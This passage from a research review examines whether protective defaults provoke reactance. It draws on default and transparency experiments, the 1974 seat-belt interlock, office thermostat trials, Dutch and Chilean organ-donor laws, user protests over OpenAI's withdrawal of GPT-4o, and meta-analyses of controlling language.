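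Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the gap may reflect reactance, but the other groups differed from the first in two ways. They had a default instead of a free choice, and the government was involved. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed a group whose employer set the default without being told to, or one in which the government recommended the plan and left people to choose.

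Another of their experiments suggests that the government's role mattered. They asked students about playing background music in workplace cafeterias to steer people towards healthier food. Opponents tended to worry about manipulation, and about the government later using similar methods for goals that people disagree about. When employers rather than the government introduced the music, students in Israel and the United States objected less, though German students objected about as much. The objections seem to reflect suspicion of whoever introduces the measure at least as much as reactance.

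Many students also disliked the savings default without intending to leave it. Among those who would have joined on their own, 59% in Germany, 42% in the United States and 26% in Israel felt negatively about the government enrolling people automatically. These students made up 44%, 33% and 21% of the whole group, including those who would not have joined, and these shares are well above the gaps in the table. If those gaps reasonably indicate how many people the default would drive away, many people who resent a default will still keep it.

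### Experiments that measured reactance

Bruns and Perino (2023, *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*) compared a default with a recommendation and a mandate in an experiment on climate protection. People saw the default as a greater threat to their freedom than the recommendation but a smaller one than the mandate. So being able to opt out easily reduces the perceived threat but doesn't remove it, as Brehm's theory would suggest.

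Arvanitis and colleagues found some evidence of harm in 2020, when they asked 139 people to choose between imaginary health insurance plans. When there were three plans, people who saw one preselected scored lower on one of three measures of autonomy (the feeling that a decision is one's own), but the default made no difference when there were nine. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 35 people. The study also made six comparisons (three measures at two menu sizes), and six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

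Three larger experiments, with a total of 2,083 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, measured perceived threat using Dillard and Shen's four statements. In the first two, people imagined renting a flat and chose between green and standard versions of ten appliances. Each green appliance added between $1 and $7 to the monthly rent. The third gave people a real 20-cent bonus to keep or donate to hurricane relief.

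In all three experiments, the green or donation default beat active choice. In the first, people chose an average of 6.75 green appliances when those were the default and 4.23 under active choice. In the second, the averages were 7.46 and 4.72. In the third, 44% donated when donation was the default, 36% under active choice and 26% when keeping the money was the default. Higher cost alone therefore doesn't make a default do worse than active choice, although it seemed to in Hedlin and Sunstein's experiment.

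The green default hardly changed perceived threat in the first two experiments. On a scale from 1 to 9, perceived threat averaged 2.33 with the default and 2.50 with active choice in the first experiment, and 2.36 and 2.27 in the second. In the third, which involved real money, it was higher with the donation default (2.95) than with active choice (2.55). Across all three experiments, the default raised perceived threat by about 0.13 standard deviations, a small but probably real difference.

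People who noticed the influence mostly didn't seem to mind it. In the donation experiment, objections to the way the choice was set up averaged 2.64 out of 9 with the default and 2.47 with active choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low averages can hide a few very angry people, so the researchers also looked at how the ratings were spread and found no separate cluster of high ratings.

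The first experiment had a flaw that could have hidden some resentment. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't say how the choice had been presented, and people with the green default failed this question more often. That left 60 people in the default group and 115 in each of the other groups. The researchers clarified the instructions for the second experiment, which had 179 people in the default group, and got much the same result.

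### Does it help to tell people about the default?

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. If he is right, a company that explains why it chose a protective default could weaken the protection. Reactance theory suggests that the explanation could even lead people to reject the default.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested a default with 214 students in Rotterdam. Each student received €10 and decided how much to give to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Students gave an average of €1.67 without a default and €3.24 when €8 was preselected.

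Three more groups saw the same €8 default with an explanation. The first read that the default might influence their decision, the second that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and the third read both. They gave €2.49, €2.92 and €2.85. All the differences among the four default groups could easily be due to chance.

After the decision, Bruns and colleagues measured perceived threat, anger and trait reactance. The explanations raised neither threat nor anger, and students with higher trait reactance didn't respond to them differently.

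These null results are weaker than they look. Contributions varied so much that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the warning about influence only if the warning reduced contributions by at least about €1.80. The default had raised them by only €1.57, so the warning could have cancelled that whole effect without the experiment reliably detecting it. The researchers also left the control group out of their analysis of threat and anger, because those students had seen no default. They therefore tested whether an explanation adds to reactance, but not whether the default itself caused any.

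In *Nudging*, Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023) ran a similar experiment online with 623 people. Participants divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and the researchers carried out one in ten decisions. Some participants saw the full €10 preselected as a donation. Others saw the same default and read that it had been chosen, based on scientific findings, to make donations as large as possible.

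The explanation didn't make people less likely to keep the default. Without it, 19% kept the default and gave everything, compared with 28% who read it in ordinary type and 26% who read it in bold. The average donation was €4.27 without the explanation and about €4.90 with it, though this difference could be due to chance. However, people with no default gave €4.13, so the undisclosed default had barely raised donations and gave people little influence to resist.

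Among participants who took longer to decide, higher trait reactance did predict a lower chance of keeping the €10 default, perhaps because these people had more time to notice the pressure. But Schütze and colleagues didn't assign anyone to decide slowly, and this part of their analysis covered only people with the €10 default. People who score high on reactance and think for longer might also be less willing to give everything away when nothing is preselected.

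The Mechanical Turk experiments also tested telling people how the format tends to affect choices. The explanation made no difference to how many green appliances they chose or how threatened they felt. In the donation experiment, the explanation raised perceived threat from 2.51 to 2.85 but didn't significantly change donations.

The results were different among people who correctly recalled the explanation, of whom 43% donated when donation was the default and 42% under active choice. Understanding the influence may have allowed them to ignore it, but there was no sign that they rebelled against it. However, nearly half of those who saw the explanation failed the recall question, and those who passed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

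People may care more about why someone explains a default than about the explanation itself. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to choose a study to take part in from five categories based on length. The site preselected studies lasting 11 to 13 minutes, and the pay was the same for any length. One group read the reason for the default and was told that the law required the site to give it. Another read the same reason but was told that the site was giving it voluntarily.

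In the first of two experiments, 94% of participants kept the default after the voluntary explanation, 57% after the required one and 61% with no explanation. The voluntary notice was also larger and more colourful, which may have helped persuade people to keep the default. In the second experiment, where the two notices were equally prominent, the corresponding figures were 71%, 53% and 44%.

Paunov and colleagues didn't measure reactance, and their results fit better with people being suspicious of whoever set the default. In their earlier experiments, people thought the setter was more sincere when it volunteered its reasons. Even the legally required explanation didn't clearly do worse than no explanation in either experiment.

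### Expected and experienced autonomy

Many surveys ask people how they would feel about a default they have never encountered. Their answers measure expected autonomy, the sense of control people think they would have. Experienced autonomy is the sense of control they report after making a real choice. Researchers have compared the two in online experiments, and *The Effect of a Default Nudge on Experienced and Expected Autonomy*, by Weijers, Wachner and de Koning, compares them in a field study on food donation.

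In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) asked people taking a five-minute questionnaire to do a longer version, which would take five more minutes for no extra pay. They preselected the longer version for some people.

In the first experiment, 451 people only imagined getting this request and then read about how the presentation might influence them. On a scale from 1 to 5, expected autonomy averaged 3.80 with the default and 3.96 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People did expect to be less satisfied with their choice if there was a default.

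In the second experiment, 454 people actually made the choice. The default raised the share choosing the longer version from 45% to 61%, but people given the default felt just as autonomous and satisfied as people without one.

The third experiment combined both approaches with 1,322 people. Among those imagining the request, expected autonomy averaged 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with one, and 3.69 when the researchers also explained how it worked. Only the last group scored significantly lower than the first. Among those making a real choice, neither the default nor the explanation affected autonomy.

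Part of the worry in the imagined version seems to come from how the default was explained. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people who read that decision makers usually don't notice this kind of influence expected to feel less autonomous than they would without a default. When the researchers left that sentence out, the difference was no longer significant.

The real choices may also understate the harm. In the third experiment, 43% of people picked the longer version without the default and about 49% with it, which was not a significant difference. A default that barely affects people's choices is unlikely to make them feel controlled. The second experiment is better evidence because its default did change what people chose. But people may also tend to regard a decision as their own once they have made it, whatever influenced them.

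Wachner and colleagues also warn against directly comparing the scores from imagined and real choices. People who only imagined the request couldn't answer it, and this alone may have made them feel less in control. The comparisons within each setting avoid that problem and suggest that people expect more harm than they later report. If a software company asks its users whether they would resent a new default, their answers will probably overstate the resentment they feel once they use it.

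### Why the results differ

The table below compares each default with a group that had no preselected option.

| Experiment | Choice | Who stood to benefit | With default | Without default | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedlin and Sunstein, $25 extra | Imagined | Environment | 39% | 56% | Inferred |
| Arad and Rubinstein, American students | Imagined | Person choosing | 60–65% | 78% | Inferred |
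| Appliances, second experiment | Imagined | Environment | 7.46 of 10 | 4.72 of 10 | Measured: no difference |
| Hurricane relief | Real | Other people | 44% | 36% | Measured: slightly more perceived threat |
| Bruns and colleagues, no explanation | Real | Environment | €3.24 | €1.67 | Measured, but not compared with the group without a default |
| Schütze and colleagues, no explanation | Real for one in ten | Environment | €4.27 | €4.13 | Trait only |
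| Wachner and colleagues, second experiment | Real | Researchers | 61% | 45% | Only autonomy measured: no difference |

Both backfires come from imagined choices, where protest had no practical consequences. A student who said they would cancel the savings plan didn't lose any interest, and nobody in the energy experiment had to arrange a new contract. Real defaults also benefit from inertia, which an imagined one can hardly reproduce. A randomised experiment on green energy defaults in Britain, described by Lund University's IIIEE, compared people's stated preferences with those revealed by their choices, and it also raised doubts about how well laboratory results carry over to real life. But imagined choices don't always produce a backfire. The appliance choices were also imagined, and the default did far better than active choice.

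Who sets a default probably matters, but these experiments can't show how much. Arad and Rubinstein's default came from a government, while researchers chose the defaults behind most of the null results. In Hedlin and Sunstein's experiment, the government had cancelled the active choice group's energy plan, yet that group chose green energy most often, so government interference alone evidently wasn't enough to turn people against the green option.

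The evidence on financial stakes is more consistent. Hedlin and Sunstein found a backfire only when the default cost people extra, and perceived threat rose in the Mechanical Turk experiments only when people stood to lose a real bonus. Those experiments changed the task along with the stakes, so the bonus may not fully explain the rise. Even so, people seem more likely to feel imposed on by a default that takes something from them.

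Most of the null results involve defaults that help other people or the environment. A safety setting can suggest that users are unable to look after themselves, and that condescension, which might provoke reactance, is largely missing from the donation experiments. The savings and insurance experiments came closer to testing a protective default. Both found some sign of resistance, though the savings experiment also involved the government and the insurance experiment was very small.

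Bruns and colleagues cite two experiments in which health defaults still worked after the researchers told people about them: a laboratory experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) and a field experiment by Kroese and colleagues (2016). Both tested defaults meant to benefit the people choosing.

Most of these experiments also presented the default only once, so they can't show whether resentment builds when people encounter it repeatedly. An exception is an online game in which groups of four decided once a day, for ten rounds, how much to contribute to a common pot. If a player didn't take part that day, a default contribution applied. Groups with a default of contributing everything showed no reactance and did better than both groups with a default of zero and groups whose members set their own defaults, which averaged 44% of the available money. But the default affected only absent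 players, so it never interrupted anyone, whereas an approval prompt has to interrupt the user to work.

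## Protective defaults that people rejected outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people live with a default for months, hear how others get around it and sometimes campaign against whoever chose it. The five cases below are useful for seeing what people do when they object to a protective default, and how much protection is lost. They are a poor guide to how often people object, because they are well known only because people did.

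### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports that in cars built before the 1972 model year, about one person in five used a lap belt and one in twenty a shoulder belt. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first required a warning light and buzzer. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or keeping it buckled behind the seat.

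From August 1973, NHTSA also required an interlock that kept the engine from starting until each person in the front had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. Requiring that order kept people from getting around the interlock by leaving the belt buckled. The interlock was more than a default because it was meant to remove the option of driving off without a belt.

Of 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars interviewed by telephone, 33% said that somebody had disabled the seat belt interlock, usually by disconnecting the seat sensor. Another 13% said they bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back or hooking it over the door handle. A further 23% wanted to disable it but hadn't, and nearly nine in ten of those had never got round to it.

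Even so, the interlock greatly increased belt use. Westefeld and Phillips also sent observers to 19 cities. In the last two months of 1974, 41% of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 5% in 1973 cars, which had only the light and buzzer. Including people who wore only a lap belt, the figures were 51% and 28%.

The interviews also allow a rough count of defiers, because 2,006 of the drivers could compare the 1974 car with another car they owned or had owned. Of the 722 who usually wore a belt in the other car, 90 wore none in the 1974 car. Of the 1,284 who usually didn't, 666 wore one in the 1974 car. So about seven drivers started wearing a belt for each one who stopped. Some of the 90 may have stopped because the new, non-detachable shoulder belt was uncomfortable.

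Most drivers who had disabled or tricked the interlock did so for practical reasons. They mainly cited inconvenience and physical discomfort (each mentioned by 12% of all drivers), followed by short trips (11%). Only 5% of all drivers, or about one in nine of those who bypassed the system, said they opposed it on principle. Another 8% mentioned feeling trapped, which could mean that they resented the system or only that the belt was tight.

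People's behaviour fits this too. Among drivers who reported no discomfort, 72% usually wore both belts, compared with 7% of those who reported the most. Disabled interlocks were more common among people who drove over 20,000 miles a year (43%) than among those who drove under 10,000 (28%), and more common in cars owned for longer. But people who resent being forced to wear a belt may find it less comfortable, or may prefer to complain about comfort, so these answers could understate reactance.

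The system also malfunctioned. In the interviews, 9% of drivers said their car had refused to start even after they fastened the belt. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the sensor in the passenger seat could register a bag of groceries as a person, and the button for bypassing a faulty interlock also failed sometimes.

NHTSA had run only one trial of how drivers would respond before it issued the rule. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), people in the trial's rental cars used belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, 49% to 51% with a light and buzzer, and 23% with neither. The difference between the interlock and the light and buzzer could have been due to chance. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and nearly the same share of owners later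 reported a disabled interlock.

In 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring either interlocks or continuous buzzers, and it allowed drivers and dealers to remove the interlocks already installed. Marist Poll reports that NHTSA attributed part of the opposition to low belt use at the time, 11% to 14% by its figures. The interlock therefore required most drivers to do something they had never chosen to do. The ban also ended the requirement for the 39% who had a working interlock and wanted to keep it.

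### Thermostats and the size of the change

Seat belts were far from what most drivers wanted, but so much else changed in 1974 that the case can't show how much the gap between a default and people's preferences matters. An experiment with office heating gives better evidence of the gap's effect. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) lowered the default temperature during winter in an office building of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They recorded the temperatures employees chose for six weeks. Anyone who felt cold could turn the thermostat back up, within a maximum.

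Brown and colleagues found that lowering the default thermostat setting by 1°C lowered the chosen temperature by an average of 0.38°C. They attribute 65% of that fall, or about 0.25°C, to the occupants' own behaviour. Lowering the default by 2°C produced a smaller reduction. *New frontiers*, an article in the market research magazine Research Live, describes this as a default that backfired. But the 2°C cut still lowered the average setting, so it didn't backfire in the sense of making the building warmer.

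The result may look like defiance, but it needs no resentment at all. Suppose that people either keep the new default or return to their old temperature. If a share *s*(*c*) of them keep a cut of *c* degrees, the average reduction is:

*c* × *s*(*c*)

In a hypothetical office, 80% of people keep a default thermostat setting that is 1°C lower and the rest change it back, so the average setting falls by 0.8°C. If the default is 2°C lower, only 30% keep it, so the average falls by 0.6°C. Doubling the cut lowers the average further only if more than half of the people who would have kept the smaller cut also keep the larger one.

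People who merely prefer a warmer room will go back to their old setting, while people showing reactance may turn the heating up higher than before to reassert their freedom. The average setting can't separate these two groups, so a researcher would need to compare each person's new setting with their old one.

Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment responded less to the default. They probably had stronger preferences and knew how to use the controls, although under Brehm's theory, people used to a freedom would also defend it more. Preference seems the best explanation because it accounts for both findings without assuming that a change of a degree or two made anyone angry.

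A later experiment, reported in *Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025), did include questions about anger. It tested several temperature defaults in 566 student rooms at the University of Delaware. Every version changed the temperatures students chose, and on average students felt neutral or slightly positive about the experiment. They mostly kept the default because changing it repeatedly took effort, because they were thinking of other people's comfort or because they didn't understand the thermostat. Some believed they couldn't change the setting. By Brehm's account, these students had no freedom to lose, so their calm is weak evidence that people accept a default they know they can change.

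How far a default is from what people prefer seems to matter for larger decisions too. Research Live cites a study of British employees whose pension plan set their default contribution at 12% of salary, the recommended level but more than most people were used to. Only 25% kept it, and 60% chose a lower rate. A less ambitious default can therefore protect more people than an ideal one if more of them keep it.

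### Refusals on the Dutch donor register

In September 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament voted, by a majority of one vote, to presume that adults consent to donating their organs unless they register an objection. Of the 23,000 new registrations the donor register received in the next two days, 19,000 were refusals, according to NL Times' *Thousands de-register as organ donor after new law* (2016). Another 4,495 people who had agreed to donate withdrew their consent.

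A recruitment drive the following month attracted a record 50,000 registrations, but 76% of them were refusals (DutchNews.nl, *New Dutch organ donation drive results massive ‘no’ vote*, 2016). By June 2017, refusals had risen by 170,000 since the vote (DutchNews.nl, *‘No organ donation’ registrations reach 170,000 since D66 bill was passed*, 2017). Refusals surged again after the upper house approved the law in February 2018. DutchNews.nl's *New organ donor law prompts flurry of ‘no donation’ registrations* (2018) counts 24,500 refusals among 29,500 new registrations, plus over 6,000 people who changed an earlier choice to a refusal.

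Opting out was easy, and anyone could reverse the choice later. Nobody needed to opt out yet, since the law didn't take effect until July 2020. People who simply didn't want to donate could have waited almost four years after the first vote, so the timing suggests that many were protesting. But the news coverage reminded people that the register existed, and some may have registered straight away so they wouldn't forget.

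The final register looks very different from those first few days. The table compares the last count before the law, from CBS's *Nearly half of Dutch population included in Donor Register* (2020), with provisional figures for 2025 from CBS's *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation*. (CBS is the Dutch statistics office.)

| Share of adults | January 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actively consent | 27% | 34% |
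| No choice made | 51%, not on the register | 24%, recorded as having no objection |
| Leave the decision to someone else | 6% | 11% |
| Refuse | 16% | 31% |

The law almost doubled the share of adults who refuse, but it more than doubled the share recorded as willing or not objecting, from 27% to 58%. The default didn't backfire, at least on the register. But silence is weaker than consent, and a registered refusal prevents relatives from agreeing to donation, as they could under the old law when the person who had died had made no choice.

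Most of the rise in refusals probably reflects existing preferences. Before the law, someone who didn't want to donate had little need to register. Afterwards, not registering counted as having no objection, so that person had to register a refusal. Refusals rose from about 1.6 million in 2016 to 2.3 million at the start of 2020, and then to 4.4 million by 2022, after the law took effect, according to CBS's *Over 4 million people withhold consent for organ donation*. The 170,000 added in the nine months after the first vote were only about 6% of the increase.

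People who switched from consent to refusal are better evidence of reactance, because they were already donors and would have remained donors under the law. About 3.6 million adults had registered consent in 2016, so the 4,495 who withdrew it in the first two days were roughly one in 800. Even they may have acted out of distrust of the government rather than to regain a freedom. CBS didn't investigate anyone's reasons (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

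The bill's sponsor, Pia Dijkstra, judged success differently, saying that "the aim of our law is to get people to make a choice". The share of adults who had recorded a choice rose from 49% in 2020 to 72% in 2024, and by that standard many of the refusals were intended results of the law.

### Presumed consent in Chile

Chile introduced presumed consent in January 2010, and organ donation fell to its lowest level in fifteen years. Zúñiga-Fajuri's *Increasing organ donation by presumed consent and allocation priority* reports 92 donors in 2010, 17% fewer than in 2009 and 40% fewer than in 2006. The default appears to have backfired by reducing donation itself, and Zúñiga-Fajuri concludes that the law made an existing decline worse.

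At first, people in Chile could refuse to be organ donors just by saying so when they obtained or renewed an identity card or driving licence. By July 2012 nearly 2.8 million had refused. In October 2013 Chile began requiring a notarised statement to refuse. It also began giving registered refusers lower priority if they ever needed an organ themselves, including those who had refused before this penalty existed.

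Donor numbers were already falling before the law, and that decline accounts for most of the drop in 2010. Zúñiga-Fajuri's percentages imply that Chile had about 153 donors in 2006 and 111 in 2009, a loss of about 14 a year. The loss in 2010 was 19, about five more than that average. With annual totals of around a hundred, a difference of five could easily be chance. A major earthquake also put hospitals out of action in February 2010.

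Refusals on the register don't seem to explain the later donation figures either. Donations recovered to 149 in 2012, when millions of people were already registered as refusers, then fell to 103 in 2013. Zúñiga-Fajuri speculates that making it harder to opt out could explain the recovery, but that change came only in October 2013.

Vera, Alegría and colleagues (2019) describe in *Donación y trasplante de órganos* how the 2010 law that changed Chile's default also moved transplant coordination from a private non-profit organisation to the health ministry. Hospitals lost many potential donors. An audit of two large hospitals in late 2014 found that staff had failed to identify 48% of possible donors in one and 61% in the other. In the region around the capital, only 36 of 84 accredited organ procurement units were operating.

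Despite presumed consent, hospital staff continued to ask relatives for permission, and a refusal could prevent donation even if the person had never registered an objection. Vera and colleagues report that more than half of families refused, compared with an international average of 40%.

Suspicion explains the refusals on the register more easily than reactance does. In a 2011 survey, over 70% of respondents didn't know what the new law covered, 12% believed that only the wealthy could get organs, and 13% feared that doctors would let registered donors die to take their organs, which would be a good reason to refuse.

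Studies disagree about whether presumed consent increases organ donation. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* reports that switching to presumed consent didn't increase donation from people who had died. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* compares countries that switched with a weighted mixture of countries that didn't, and finds substantial increases in Argentina and Wales. Neither study gives much reason to think that presumed consent generally reduces donation.

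### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access there to an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. Until then, the affected users could only accept the replacement, switch to another company or complain.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

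To test whether losing a choice contributed to the protest, Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described such a loss. Lai used separate lists to identify posts demanding rights or a say in decisions, and posts expressing grief or a sense of betrayal.

| How the post described lost choice | Posts | Demanded rights | Expressed grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only indirectly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
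| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Demands for rights were over three times as common in the posts that described coercion, while grief was about equally common in all three groups. Reactance would produce this pattern, and Lai calls it consistent with a similar mechanism. This case also fits the theory's basic condition better than the others do, because these users had been choosing GPT-4o for months before OpenAI took that choice away.

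But the pattern rests on 16 posts out of 31. Only 381 accounts wrote all 1,482 posts, so a few prolific users could have produced much of the pattern. The main confidence intervals treat the posts as independent. Someone who complains of being forced is also likely to talk about rights, since both express the same complaint. Only 72 posts, about 5%, explicitly described losing a choice, although Lai warns that the word lists missed some. Attachment to a product that people liked explains more of the protest than reactance does.

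Few of the complaints were about protection. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and users objected that it was colder, less creative or worse for their work. The user who made the comparison with a tyrannical parent expressed the kind of resentment a condescending safeguard might cause, but was objecting to OpenAI's judgement about quality.

OpenAI came closer to a protective default when it later began routing sensitive chats to other models. Users who pick one model and get an answer from another may feel that OpenAI considers them fragile. Lai's posts end before the routing began and before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in 2026, so they can't show whether people resented being protected or just missed the old model. A clearer test would be to route the same chats with and without an option to switch back, and compare the complaints.

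### Removing an option and preselecting one

| Case | Was an option removed? | Distance from what people wanted | Public meaning of refusing | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Yes, though owners could disable it | Large for most drivers | Little for the driver at the plug, more in politics | Friction |
| Office thermostats | No | Small for a 1°C cut, larger for 2°C | None | Preference |
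| Dutch donor register | No | Large for people unwilling to donate | Strong after the two votes | Preference, with some protest |
| Chile's donor law | No | Large for people who distrusted the system | Some | Suspicion for the refusals, hospital failings for most of the low donation |
| GPT-4o | Yes, for several days | Large for attached users | Strong | Attachment, with signs of reactance |

When people who objected to a default could opt out, they mostly did. Dutch and Chilean objectors registered a refusal to donate their organs, and office workers turned up the heating. In the two cases where they had no such choice, people pressured those responsible into reversing the decision. Congress abolished the seat-belt interlock requirement within about a year, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. By contrast, the Dutch donation law remains in force, and Chile responded to mass refusal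 by making it harder to refuse.

This fits the finding by Bruns and Perino that people see a mandate as a greater threat to their freedom than a default. When people can opt out, the angriest can leave instead of campaigning against the default, which may help it survive for everyone else. But the politics differ between cases, and two reversals are too few to establish a rule.

Removing an option can also protect more people while the restriction lasts. In a 1975 study described by the Transportation Research Board, drivers wore at least a lap belt in 59% of cars with interlocks, compared with 28% of 1973 cars with buzzers and 23% of 1972 cars with neither. The buzzer left people free to drive unbelted, and most did. It seems to have been unpopular too, since many drivers who had one in NHTSA's rental trial said they would disconnect it. People may therefore dislike a safeguard even when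 it keeps an option available, if it annoys those who use that option.

Of the three features, how far a default is from what people prefer has the strongest evidence, because Brown and colleagues varied it while keeping the building, the controls and the employer the same. It can also explain much of the resistance elsewhere. Most drivers in 1974 didn't wear seat belts, and many people who refused on the donor registers had probably never wanted to donate. Someone judging a new protective default could learn a lot from what people currently choose without it.

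The public meaning of a refusal seems mainly to affect its timing. Dutch refusals jumped within days of each vote, when refusing could also express an opinion about parliament. Turning up an office thermostat made no political statement, and the only record of resistance there was the temperature. An announcement can therefore lead some people to refuse sooner than they would have, and others to refuse who would otherwise have stayed with the default. Researchers can't separate these two groups using a count taken that week.

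### Short protests and lasting losses

The first reaction to a protective default can be a poor guide to its eventual effect. The Dutch figures looked worst in the first week, when more than four in five new registrations were refusals, so an evaluation that stopped after a month would have underestimated the law. The interlock's results looked best at the start, and an equally short evaluation would have overestimated it. In February 1974, 64% of the people observed in 1974 cars wore both belts, but by November only 41% did, as owners tired of the system, learned how to disable it or had it break down.

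The political reaction to the interlock did more lasting damage than drivers did by unplugging it. Congress allowed only a four-to-eight-second reminder in its place. In a trial with 818 rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with that reminder wore both belts as they left, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The most effective system in the trial included a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up. Yet the brief reminder was still the federal standard in 2004, thirty years after the law.

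Automotive Fleet reports that belt use also fell back, with a later NHTSA survey putting overall use at about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier, when more interlocks were still working. That is close to the level before the interlock, so the episode seems to have left drivers with no lasting habit of wearing belts, but it probably didn't make them less likely to wear one.

When people refuse a default in anger, the refusal may long outlast the anger. The number of refusals on the Dutch register barely changed after the law took effect, from 4.37 million in 2022 to 4.33 million in 2025. In Chile, almost 4 million people were on the register of refusers by 2019. Once someone has refused, inertia keeps the refusal in place, just as it would have kept the default in place.

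Chile tried to undo this in 2019 with a law that required people who had opted out to confirm their decision within a year. The Delaware researchers did something similar on a smaller scale by resetting students' thermostats. Students could still choose a warmer room, but had to do so again after each reset. The researchers estimate that more efficient heating settings could cut the energy used by the rooms' heating units by about 28% in winter, and that restoring the default every week would save about another 9%.

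## How strong and how replicable the evidence is

The idea that protective defaults provoke reactance and backfire combines four claims, each of which goes further than the one before. Researchers have tested the first claim many times and the others much less. In the table, "strong" means several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) agree, "limited" means only one experiment tested the claim directly, and "weak" means the support comes from correlations, imagined choices or indirect signs.

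| Claim | Grade | Number and type of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling language raises anger and perceived threat | Strong | Two recent meta-analyses, of 33 and 35 studies, and an older one of 20, probably with many studies in common |
| Defaults feel more threatening than recommendations | Limited | One experiment comparing the two, and three comparing a default with active choice |
| Reactance makes some people leave a default | Weak, though plausible | Two experiments with indirect signs of it, and a few real cases |
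| A protective default leaves fewer people protected than no default | Weak, and most results point the other way | Ten experiments that included a group with no default, two of which found a backfire; 58 comparisons of opposite defaults, two of which ran the wrong way |

### Controlling language

The newest meta-analysis of reactance covers research from 2005 to 2024. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, found that controlling language raised anger (a correlation of 0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to this difference in standard deviations:

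*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.21 is equivalent to a difference in anger of about 0.43 standard deviations. Roughly two-thirds of the people who read a controlling message would be angrier than the average reader of a milder one.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and its findings generally agree with reactance theory. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pooled studies showed controlling words made people feel more threatened, and that people who felt more threatened showed more reactance. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis, which supported treating anger and negative thoughts as one response, drew on the same line of research. The three probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

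It is less clear which words cause reactance. Most experiments changed several features of a message at once, and Ma and colleagues found that the number of threatening features didn't predict how strongly people reacted. A company can't tell from this research whether removing "must" from a prompt will be enough to avoid reactance. The studies also measured anger and counterarguments, which are only signs of reactance. Schumpe and Leander point out that the motivation to restore a freedom remains largely a theoretical assumption.

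The effect on persuasion is smaller. Li and Shi report a correlation of −0.23 between anger and persuasion. If wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, and the anger really caused the resistance, the overall correlation would be:

0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

That is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If 13% of users would opt out anyway, a shift of this size would raise that to about 16%. The estimate is rough because people who already disagree with a message may get angrier at it, and because agreeing with a message is different from changing a setting.

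The correlation shows only that angrier people were less persuaded, which could be true even if nobody did the opposite of what they were told. Hong Kong Baptist University's press release *Ditch the directives* goes much further and claims that forceful language drives people to do the exact opposite.

The press release also reports more reactance to text than to video, and more when a message concerns repeated behaviour, such as daily habits. Approval prompts are text and concern repeated actions, but the second finding doesn't show what happens when people see the same message many times.

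### Defying a recommendation

Bruns and Perino's experiment supports the second claim and is the only direct comparison. The three Mechanical Turk experiments compared defaults with active choice instead, and the difference in perceived threat was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

The third claim is about what people do when they feel threatened. In a well-known test, *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) asked 130 students to choose between four imaginary granola bars, described by taste, calories and shelf life. One of the better bars beat one of the worse bars on both taste and calories. Each student read a strong recommendation for or against one of these two bars, from either a health magazine or a shopper who had taken part in a taste test.

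93% of students chose the better bar when the magazine recommended against it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. Students who read the advice against it were much less satisfied with their decision (4.7 versus 8.8 out of 10). The shopper's advice made no significant difference.

These percentages represent 13 of 14 students and 12 of 17, and with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The main analysis instead counted how many of each student's three free bars would be the better kind. The averages were 2.71 and 2.12, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

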